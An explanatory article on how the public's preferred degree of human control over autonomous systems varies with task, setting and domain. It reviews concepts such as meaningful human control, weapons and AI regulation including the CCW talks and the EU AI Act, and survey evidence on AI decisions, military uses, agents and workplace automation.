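# How public preferences for human control of autonomous systems depend on context

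## What human control means and how it can depend on context

Preferences about human control of autonomous systems are people's views on how far humans should direct machines that can act by themselves. A submarine that clears mines from empty water and a drone that bombs populated areas may both select their own targets, but a fault in the drone might kill civilians, while the submarine's owner might lose only the vessel. Australian researchers have asked members of the public about a similar pair of systems.

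An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that makes decisions or acts with little or no human intervention, such as a drone, a driverless car or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). Its *task* is what it does, such as clearing mines. Its *operating context* is where and under what conditions it does the task, and its *domain* is the field of use, such as medicine or defence. The submarine and the drone share a domain but differ in task and operating context, so a person who wants closer control of the drone may be reacting to the bombs, the residents below, or both. *Context-sensitivity* is variation in the control a person or population wants across tasks, operating contexts or domains.

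Some drones are not autonomous, such as those whose remote operators make every decision about targets. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets using sensor data, and its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert group on these weapons, told delegates in September 2026 that the group's working description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose, according to an automatic UN transcript. On that reading, a weapon that can select its own targets is autonomous whether it is used over open sea or over a town, so the difference between those settings has to be reflected in the control that people require.

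### Forms of control

Human control comes in several forms, which differ in when a person acts and in what the system does if that person does not respond.

| Form of control | When the person acts | What the system does if the person stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior approval | Before each action | Waits |
| Approval only when the system is unsure | Before the actions it flags as doubtful | Waits on those, goes ahead with the rest |
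| Monitoring with a veto | During the action | Goes ahead |
| Geographical limits | Before the mission | Acts inside the boundary, never outside it |
| Later review | After the action | Has already acted |

A human is *in the loop* when they must approve each decision before the system acts, and *on the loop* when they monitor the system as it acts and can veto its decisions. Neither term covers setting boundaries for the system or reviewing its decisions later, although a boundary may restrain a system better than a tired supervisor does.

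These arrangements fail in different ways. If a system requests approval only in doubtful cases, the safeguard depends on how well the system estimates its own uncertainty. A submarine that classifies a fishing boat as a mine with high confidence will not request approval. A veto works only if the supervisor spots the error in time. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who merely monitor an automated system become less aware of the situation and find it harder to step in. A boundary needs no attention once the mission has started, but it does not protect a person inside it. Later review cannot undo the action under review and can only prevent similar ones.

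Engineers often place systems on a single scale from manual to autonomous, such as the car industry's levels of driving automation or the ten-step ranking proposed by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) shows that such scales miss differences between a system's functions. A weapon has at least four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), and each can have its own degree of autonomy. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself but does not choose its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous and it cannot move by itself. Which of the two is more autonomous therefore depends on which function matters.

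Forms of control are also hard to rank. One drone might have to stay inside a small zone but be impossible to recall, while another can fly anywhere but is watched by an operator who can stop it. Neither is clearly under more human control. In empty water, a boundary might provide nearly all the control needed because hardly anyone is there, but in a town, people walk in and out of any zone. Someone who accepts a boundary for the submarine but wants prior approval for the drone is therefore choosing a different kind of control, and perhaps a different amount. A survey that offered only a slider from manual to autonomous would record a difference in amount but miss the difference in kind.

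Firlej and Taeihagh instead distinguish between direct and indirect control. *Direct control* is how far a system depends on a human, for example whether an operator can override its decision. *Indirect control* is how much trust the system's performance deserves, which designers can raise through testing before anyone uses it. A system can have a high degree of one and a low degree of the other. In their survey of nine countries, Jungherr and colleagues also combine two dimensions, the degree of automation and whether the use is lethal, so a respondent can accept full automation for one military purpose and reject it for another.

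### Meaningful human control

A person can have a formal place in the process and still have almost no influence over the result. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the UN talks, which described an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes the machine recommends. Such an operator exercises little or no judgement. Jungherr and colleagues similarly require anyone "in the loop" to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, be able to step in, and answer for the outcome.

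Control that passes this sort of test is usually called *meaningful human control*. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with introducing the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of the UN talks. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

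The tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Tracking corresponds to this responsiveness, and tracing to ownership of the mechanism.

Suppose a naval officer wants an autonomous submarine to destroy mines without harming any divers. The submarine meets the tracking condition if it holds off whenever a diver comes near a mine, even with no radio link to the ship. It meets the tracing condition if the officer who launched it knows, for example, that its sonar cannot tell a diver from a seal in murky water, and takes responsibility for sending it there anyway. If nobody knew about the sonar's limitation, tracing fails even when the mission goes well. So a machine could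 be under meaningful human control without anyone steering it in real time, and an approval button might not be enough to provide that control.

This account also explains why the right amount of supervision could depend on context. The law of war requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties require little of a machine clearing mines in empty water, but they may all apply within seconds when a machine operates over a street. The same software could therefore satisfy the tracking condition at sea but not in a town, where live human approval could supply the responsiveness the machine lacks.

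The two conditions do not establish how much control is enough. Liu and Xu concede that the term has no universally accepted definition, and they report US criticism of it as subjective and ambiguous. They suggest matching the level of control to the risk, with full autonomy for routine work such as data entry, human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and a human decision every time for surgical robots and autonomous weapons. This is easy to apply, but it brings back the single scale. It also requires the same level of control for all autonomous weapons, whatever the task and wherever they operate, so it misses the contrast between open water and a town.

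### Three patterns of variation

"It depends on the context" can describe three different findings, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a hospital runs one robot that delivers linen and another that delivers medicines. A nurse rates how much control she wants over each, from 0 (none) to 10 (approving every move). During the day, she gives the linen robot a 2 and the medicine robot a 5.

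- **The amount changes.** At night she gives them 4 and 7. She wants more control of both, and the medicine robot still needs more than the linen robot.
- **The ranking of uses changes.** At night she gives them 6 and 4. The linen robot now needs the closer watch, and a hospital rule that medicines always require more control than linen would no longer match her view.
- **A reason changes direction.** She explains the 6 and the 4 by the same fact, that few staff are about. For the linen robot this means that nobody will notice if it blocks a fire door, so she wants more control. For the medicine robot it means that nobody is free to approve each delivery, so she settles for less. A consideration that someone gives as a ground for more control of one system and for less control of another is a *reversed reason*.

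The patterns need different evidence. Ratings of a single robot by day and by night are enough to show a change in amount. Showing a change in ranking requires ratings of at least two uses in both conditions. Ratings alone can never show that a reason has reversed, because the researcher also has to know why people chose as they did. The ratings may even stay the same when a reason reverses, if another concern offsets the effect.

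If the average ranking differs between two surveys, individuals may have reordered their priorities, or different people may have answered.

### Official rules that let control vary

Governments already write rules that make the required control depend on circumstances, though they mostly don't specify which circumstances matter. For example, the US Department of Defense's 2012 Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, US officials avoided the word "control" because it could suggest constant human input, and they relied heavily on testing, verification and training before use. Still, under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should seek further human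 input or break off, which is one of the direct forms of control.

Six years later, the US Department of Transportation took the opposite approach. Its 2018 guidance document, AV 3.0, no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needs human control. The document was not formal policy, but Firlej and Taeihagh treat it as policy in practice. Several states still required human control, for instance through safety drivers, so the rules differed within transport as well as between transport and defence. Danger alone cannot explain the contrast between the two fields, since cars kill people too. Firlej and Taeihagh say the military debate centred on the fear of losing control over life and death, while the transport debate centred on the benefits of no longer needing a driver. Their evidence is limited to what officials wrote in public documents from 2012 to 2018, and some military rules on the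 use of force are classified.

That comparison is now out of date. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023 and kept the requirement of appropriate human judgement. IANS reported in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* that President Trump ordered a further update in June 2026 and that the department had not released it by late September.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about what control should depend on. Article 14(3) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to match their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

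The main international forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states decide by consensus. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair asked states what this meant, including which contextual factors should decide the amount and timing of control, and whether in some situations people could exercise it before the system selects a target. The disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will reprinted his questions in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

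The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch described it as requiring control and human judgement and specifying how people exercise them, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing traceability matters particularly for the tracing condition, because connecting an outcome to a responsible person is harder when nobody can reconstruct how the system arrived at it. IANS, relaying The Washington Post, adds that the two delegations removed a provision under which humans would have reviewed targets identified by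 AI before an attack. This provision would have required the same form of control in every setting.

Governments interpret the remaining text differently. Russia told the other parties that human control matters for compliance with the law, and that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that it allows autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised. The group adopted neither as its common reading, but the two positions show how states could both endorse human control and still set quite different requirements for the same drone over the same town.

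The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. A News's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Existing humanitarian law still applies, but the convention has no dedicated protocol on how much human control an autonomous weapon requires, whether it is used at sea or over a town.

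## Population surveys that ask about many uses of AI

Asking the same people about several uses of AI in one survey can show which circumstances the public thinks should determine how much human control is required. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) points out that separate surveys on separate uses are hard to compare because they are done at different times and with different groups of people. One survey may question students, for example, and another business professionals.

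Surveys that ask about many uses of AI mostly vary the task and the domain, for instance from setting an insurance premium to releasing a prisoner. They rarely keep the task fixed and change only the operating context. They can therefore show whether people want more human control over a diagnosis than over an insurance premium, but not whether people want more human control over a drone when it flies over a town than when it flies over open sea.

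### Loans, patients and prisoners

Baumann and colleagues asked two samples of Swiss adults the same questions, 1,514 in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. Respondents read one-line descriptions of seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting a liability insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants for interview, discontinuing a therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each decision, they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable). They also chose which of four arrangements was the best way to make the decision. The table gives the shares averaged over all seven decisions.

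| Arrangement | What it means | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | The AI system decides independently | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decision with human oversight | The AI system decides, a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI-assisted human decision | A human decides, the AI system advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human only | A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
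| Don't know | | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Among the four arrangements, only the rise in "human only" and the fall in "AI decision with human oversight" are statistically significant. Two thirds of the answers in 2023 still combined a human with an AI system. Baumann and colleagues treat the oversight option as a human on the loop, but it describes a person who "always" checks, which is more than that term requires. Some people who chose this option might therefore reject looser supervision.

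These averages hide large differences between decisions. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans to handle the decisions that Baumann and colleagues class as high-impact: prisoner release, therapy discontinuation, hiring and diagnosis. The figure for diagnosis alone is probably lower, since respondents with only a general education wanted more human control over diagnosis than graduates did, and just 30.9% of them chose "human only". Only about 3% of respondents accepted AI without human oversight for discontinuing a therapy, while around 40% found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news.

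The ranking of the decisions seems to have stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, although the ratings shifted. Prisoner release, therapy discontinuation and hiring were the least acceptable uses in both waves. On a scale of desired human control from 1 (AI only) to 4 (human only), insurance premiums went from 2.33 to 2.58 and loans from 2.55 to 2.81, so the gap between them barely changed. Diagnosis was more acceptable than therapy discontinuation in both years, among men and women and among French and German speakers. Women rated the acceptability of the two at 2.57 and 2.13 in 2022, and at 2.32 and 1.83 in 2023. Both are medical decisions based on a patient's condition, so the domain can't explain the difference in acceptance.

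French-speaking Switzerland may be an exception. In about 18 months, the share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide on discontinuing a therapy rose from 30.2% to 56.5%, while the share among German speakers rose from 28.4% to 31.6%. French speakers' preference for human control in hiring stayed about the same, so which of the two decisions they most want humans to control may have changed. A national average can hide a shift like this because German speakers are the larger group.

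The cause of the overall change is unclear. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news reports about the errors and biases of language models made people more sceptical, but their design cannot test this. None of the seven case descriptions mentions a chatbot, yet acceptance fell significantly in four or five cases (the paper gives both counts), and the desire for human control rose significantly in five. People may have applied a new impression of AI in general to its use by insurers and parole boards.

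### Protections in eight everyday decisions

*Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (Holm, Ploug and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of Danes from December 2021, a month before the first Swiss wave. Of the 900 members of a representative panel who were invited, 643 completed the questionnaire. Respondents imagined an AI system making a decision about them personally and rated five protections using statements that began "It is important for me that…". The scale ran from 1 (completely agree) to 5 (completely disagree), so lower averages mean greater importance.

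| Decision | A human is responsible | A human can explain it | The AI does not discriminate | I know AI is involved | It performs at least as well as a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical diagnosis | 1.36 | 1.49 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Police investigation of a burglary | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.52 | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 1.59 | 1.73 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 1.63 |
| Early retirement pension | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
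| Nursery place | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.74 |
| Consumer loan | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| Car insurance premium | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Parking ticket | 1.90 | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.87 | 1.80 |

All the averages are below 2, so respondents on average more than agreed that each protection matters, even for a parking ticket. Holm and colleagues therefore emphasise how similar the answers are. They find that respondents rate the protections as slightly more important when more is at stake, with no consistent difference between public authorities and companies.

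The five protections do not vary equally, though. The importance of having a responsible human, the protection closest to human control, depends most on the use. It differs by 0.54 points between diagnosis and parking tickets, and six of the seven other decisions differ significantly from diagnosis. This protection ranks first of the five for a diagnosis and last, by a few hundredths of a point, for a parking ticket. People want non-discrimination to much the same degree for every decision. Its importance varies by only 0.16 points, and no other decision differs significantly from diagnosis.

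The differences may be small partly because of the question. People can agree that a protection is important without giving anything up, and once most have ticked "completely agree", a higher-stakes decision can't score much higher. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study trade-offs between protections or how much people would pay for them. They also left out trivial uses, where people might have cared much less.

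Responsibility is also not quite the same as control, since a chief physician can be responsible for a machine's diagnosis that nobody approved beforehand. Holm and colleagues conclude that people want a human to make the final decision, which goes further than the statement respondents rated.

### Military uses in nine countries

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed two earlier surveys, from 2018 and 2020, each with a representative sample of 1,000 US adults. Respondents rated their support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence on a four-point scale. The researchers expected weapons to get the least support, because ordinary people have no experience of operating them and worry about civilian deaths. Opposition to the military applications grew slightly between the two years. These results are now mainly of historical interest, as they predate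 both ChatGPT and the large-scale use of AI in the war in Ukraine. They are also ambiguous, because someone who opposes "autonomous weapons" may object to the weapons, to the autonomy or only to the combination.

Jungherr and colleagues tried to separate the two. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users for them in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Each cell of the grid below gives the simple average of the nine country means, followed by the lowest and highest country.

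| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Non-lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images: 5.27 (Finland 5.04, China 5.50) | Recommending safe evacuation routes: 5.15 (UK 4.94, China 5.47) | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.10 (UK 4.71, China 5.52) |
| **Lethal** | Identifying targets for future air strikes: 5.05 (UK 4.67, China 5.41) | Suggesting attack options during combat: 4.92 (UK 4.45, China 5.40) | Destroying enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 (UK 3.89, Taiwan 5.06) |

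The average ratings of five of the six uses lie within 0.35 points of each other. The fully autonomous weapon is 0.42 points below the next lowest, and it came last in every country. Neither lethality nor automation made much difference alone. In Germany, Spain and Taiwan, choosing targets for air strikes even scored marginally higher than disrupting enemy communications. The autonomous drones averaged only 0.06 points below evacuation routes. People disliked the combination of lethality and automation, though not overwhelmingly. Jungherr and colleagues put the midpoint of their scale at 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The autonomous weapon's average rating was above 4 in every country except the United Kingdom.

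Moving from attack suggestions to automatic destruction lowered the average rating by 0.65 points in Germany and 0.52 in the United States, but only 0.22 in Taiwan. In all nine countries, respondents disagreed more about the autonomous weapon than about any other use. The United States average of 4.31 therefore includes many people who found it quite appropriate and many who found it quite inappropriate. Jungherr and colleagues advise treating comparisons of country averages as approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

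The six items in the grid also differ in task, which makes them harder to compare. The item on evacuation routes concerns saving lives and the one on attack suggestions concerns killing, so they differ in purpose as well as in lethality. Only the last item, on the fully autonomous weapon, explicitly rules out human intervention. The drone item describes drones controlled by an AI system, and respondents could easily imagine an officer monitoring them. If many did, the survey understates how much they mind non-lethal autonomy, and responses to the fully autonomous weapon differ from the rest partly because of the item's wording. That item also describes a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition.

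The share of people who answered "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who object on principle to machines that kill were more likely to give no rating at all, as were women, older people and those with less education. The averages above include only people who gave ratings, so they may overstate public support somewhat.

### General attitudes against context

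Jungherr and colleagues found that people's views of AI in general help a great deal in predicting what they think of a particular use, which suggests that their answers do not depend heavily on context. The researchers averaged each respondent's six ratings into a single measure of support for military AI and tested what predicted it, controlling for age, gender, education and country. The best predictor was the belief that AI benefits society, for example by driving economic growth or helping governments plan. With other factors held constant, each extra point on this seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support. A favourable view of military force was the next best predictor, at 0.17 points. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with overall support.

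Respondents who supported non-lethal uses of AI, such as reading satellite images, also tended to support lethal ones, such as choosing targets. The correlation between their average ratings of the two categories was 0.77. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries. These results are evidence against a strong effect of context, at least within the military domain.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Averaging the six ratings removes the differences between uses before the analysis begins, so the analysis did not compare general attitudes with context. It tested which people are more supportive, which a general attitude is well placed to predict, and not whether people treat one use differently from another. If everyone rated the autonomous weapon exactly two points below the satellite images, general attitudes could still predict perfectly who gives high ratings,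 even though everyone distinguishes sharply between the two uses.

Two respondents one standard deviation apart in their belief in AI's benefits (roughly the gap between an average person and a clearly enthusiastic one) differ by 0.63 points in overall support. The most and least accepted uses differ by 0.77 points. So in this survey, the difference between those two uses matters roughly as much as a fairly ordinary difference in outlook.

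Jungherr and colleagues also modelled support for the autonomous weapon separately, and here the reasons behind the ratings did depend on context. Each standard deviation of principled opposition went with 0.17 points less support for the weapon, compared with 0.02 for the overall measure. Belief in AI's benefits remained a far stronger predictor, at 0.74. People thus seem to object specifically to machines that kill on their own, and they hardly extend this objection to other military AI.

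Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it, or that they regard AI as important in every respect. Some respondents may also tend to pick high numbers throughout, since belief in AI's benefits, belief in its risks and confidence in the international order all went with more support. That habit would exaggerate the link between general attitudes and support for military AI. And because respondents answered only once, their views on military AI could also have shaped their views on AI in general.

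The civilian surveys give mixed evidence that a general attitude to AI shapes these preferences. Danes who were more pessimistic about AI attached more importance to the five protections in all eight decisions, which fits that idea. In the United States, Horowitz and colleagues found that people who were familiar with AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. Familiarity is not the same as thinking AI beneficial, so this does not contradict the newer military survey, but it does show that a factor can predict support for some uses of AI and not others.

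The Swiss data make it harder to argue that acceptance of AI reflects only a general attitude toward it. In 2023, women's acceptance was 0.51 points lower than men's for diagnosis, 0.26 lower for prisoner release and 0.23 lower for therapy discontinuation, but did not differ significantly for fake news, hiring, loans or insurance. General wariness of AI among women should have lowered their ratings for every use.

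How much context matters also depends on how different the uses are. The Swiss survey covered uses as different as discontinuing a therapy and detecting fake news, and the answers varied very widely. Answers barely differed across the six military uses, which are all in one domain and mostly involve an enemy. The Swiss respondents also chose between arrangements of control, whereas respondents to the military survey rated only how appropriate each use was. Someone who rates target selection at 5 out of 7 may be assuming that an officer will check every target. The small differences between military uses therefore do not prove that people would accept the same control for all of them.

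### What a general question leaves out

National polls often ask about human control without naming any use of AI. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was highly important to keep AI under human control. This shows that the concern is widespread, but gives very little information about which systems people have in mind or what they would count as control.

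The Swiss survey suggests how much variety a single percentage in favour of human control may hide. In 92% of the 2023 answers, a human had some part in the decision. Most of these respondents might well have said yes if asked whether human control of AI is important. Yet their answers were divided between a human who checks the machine, a human who is advised by it and a human who works without it, and the division changed from one decision to the next.

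The "right to a human" in a Johns Hopkins poll is also ambiguous. It could mean that a person has to approve a decision before it takes effect, or that someone will hear an appeal afterwards. An appeal might be nearly as good as prior approval when a loan is refused, but it could come too late when a therapy is discontinued.

The broad principles people endorse can also sound stricter than their judgements about specific machines. Jungherr and colleagues asked respondents whether machines should never decide over life and death without human control. Agreement was strong, averaging from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany on a seven-point scale. Yet in the same survey, a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved received an average rating of 4.15 in Germany and 4.98 in China. Some respondents may have pictured it shooting down empty drones, and some may have made an exception for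 defence. In either case, a poll that asked only about the principle would have suggested a near-consensus against such weapons, which the ratings of the specific system do not support.

General questions also leave people to imagine the circumstances. In a 2018 American survey cited by Horowitz and colleagues, 30% supported developing AI for warfare, but support rose to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. The first figure alone doesn't show how many people's answers depended on what a rival was doing.

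## Surveys of what people would hand over to agents and robots

The Swiss adults who wanted a human to decide on a prisoner's release were asking for a safeguard on a system that somebody else would run. In surveys about AI agents and household robots, respondents are instead the users, who choose whether to hand over a task and can usually take it back.

Control means something different when a system does a person's own tasks. Someone who wants human control over loan decisions wants a bank employee to be involved, and the bank pays for the employee's time. But to control an agent that books her flights, she has to check the options herself, so more control leaves her with more of the work she hoped to avoid. She may also keep a task because she enjoys it, a reason that hardly applies to decisions about other people's loans. "Human control" also becomes ambiguous, because the human could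 be the user or a stranger who works for her.

The two positions can overlap. An employer who lets an agent sort job applications is a user, but the applicants are in much the same position as the prisoner.

### Forty-five tasks from everyday life

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). They wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine domains, and each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario per domain. Respondents said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

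| Domain | Two of its five tasks | Average automation wanted (0–4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels, making a packing list | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language, writing and debugging code | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes, checking for gas leaks or intruders | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions, adjusting a budget | 2.07 |
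| Workplace | Preparing expense claims, reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Interpreting symptoms, planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles, editing video | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

Eight of the nine averages lie within half a point of each other, and the ninth, for mental health, is clearly lower. Respondents wanted no AI in 31.8% of the mental health scenarios, compared with 10.4% of the travel scenarios. Answers about personal finance were more divided than their average suggests, with 18.7% "none" and 17.0% "the entire amount". Both shares are among the highest of any domain.

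That split could reflect differences between respondents or between tasks, since different respondents saw different finance scenarios. Each task drew fewer than 60 answers on average, so Wheeler and colleagues did not compare individual tasks. A domain's score depends on which five tasks they chose to represent it. Most mistakes in the travel scenarios would waste only time or money, so travel might have scored lower if one of its tasks had been finding a doctor abroad.

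Trust roughly followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), respondents trusted a human worker (3.41) and a team of a human and an AI (3.43) about equally. They trusted an agent on its own less (3.02). Their trust in the agent was highest for learning (3.33) and travel (3.32) and lowest for mental health (2.49).

### Nine answers from one person

Separate surveys of different groups are hard to compare, as the Swiss researchers pointed out. When one person rates both booking a holiday and coping with stress, her general view of AI and her habit of picking high or low numbers affect both answers, so those traits can't easily explain why she rates one higher. Differences between one person's answers are therefore stronger evidence of context-sensitivity than differences between groups. The Swiss and Danish surveys had this advantage too, but they asked about decisions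 that institutions make.

Respondents apparently went through the domains in one fixed order, from household tasks to finance, which may have affected their answers. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the results, since the scores rise and fall rather than moving steadily in one direction. But learning came straight after mental health, and practising Spanish may seem especially harmless to someone who has just imagined an agent handling their emotional distress.

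The averages also don't show how many people gave different answers for different areas. The 0.89-point gap between travel and mental health could mean that nearly everyone wanted about one step less automation for mental health, or that fewer than a quarter chose "the entire amount" for travel and "none" for mental health while the rest gave the same answer for both.

The scores are also probably too high for the general public. About 62% of respondents had a positive or very positive attitude to AI, and 54% used language models at least daily. In a 2025 Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The gaps between domains might also be smaller among the general public, because people who have never used an agent might refuse nearly everything. Respondents also answered alone, without the information and discussion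 that public forums on agents provide.

### What went with wanting more automation

Wheeler and colleagues tested which of a respondent's other answers predicted how much automation they wanted. Their regression controlled for the domain and the respondent's background, and accounted for the tendency of one person's nine answers to be similar.

| Answer about the same task | Change in automation wanted (0–4 scale) |
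| --- | --- |
| Trust in the agent, per point | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to lead in a human-AI team, per point | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money, per point | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, per point | −0.08 |
| Privacy concern, per point | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Effect on the well-being of people they care about, per point | −0.02 (not significant) |

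The largest coefficients are the least informative, because someone who wants an agent to do the whole task will almost inevitably say that they trust it and want it to lead. Earlier use of AI is also hard to interpret, since people may try it precisely on the tasks they want to get rid of.

Worry about fulfilment has nothing to do with whether the agent does the job well, so its effect, though modest, suggests that a better agent would not persuade everyone to hand over more. Moving from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" goes with about 0.3 points less automation, whereas the same move on the trust scale goes with about 1.9 points more.

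The model's estimate of zero for privacy may understate how much privacy matters to respondents. They worried about it most in mental health and personal finance, and those who feared a leak may already have expressed that fear by giving the agent a low trust score. The model also estimates one average effect across all nine domains. If a consideration made people want more automation in one domain and less in another, the two effects could cancel out, and Wheeler and colleagues did not test for this.

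General attitude to AI added almost nothing to a model that already included trust in the agent for the particular task. But in the nine-country military survey, belief in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support. The two findings are compatible, since people who are enthusiastic about AI probably trust agents more on every task, and trust would then account for most of the effect of their enthusiasm in the first model.

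### Doing the task and having the final say

Respondents who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 25.6% did both. Wheeler and colleagues interpret these answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the user keeps the important decisions. One respondent wanted prior approval only for the step that would commit them. The agent would find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

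The evidence that most users want to keep oversight is weaker than the paper suggests. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the user. The share of users who want oversight may be much higher, since nobody prompted respondents to mention it, but these answers can't show that.

The results show that people can want an agent to do much of a task and still want to stay involved. In the regression, how much collaboration respondents thought a task needed was unrelated to how much automation they wanted. Learning scored high on both. For example, a person studying Spanish might let an agent plan every lesson but would still have to do the speaking herself.

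### Workers and their own tasks

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) examined paid work in more detail. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks that can be done on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. They considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job, then said how much they wanted an AI to do it for them.

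Workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of the tasks. Their most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, however, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint. One art director was happy for AI to take over tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." Across all occupations, workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and of tasks whose loss might put them out of work (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, but enjoyment seems to matter at least as much as job security.

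Shao and colleagues also introduced a Human Agency Scale with five levels. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. H3 is an equal partnership. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5.

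The researchers call these ratings the level workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". The ratings therefore mix what workers want with what they believe agents can do. A bookkeeper who wants to hand off her invoices might still choose H4 because she expects the agent to make mistakes.

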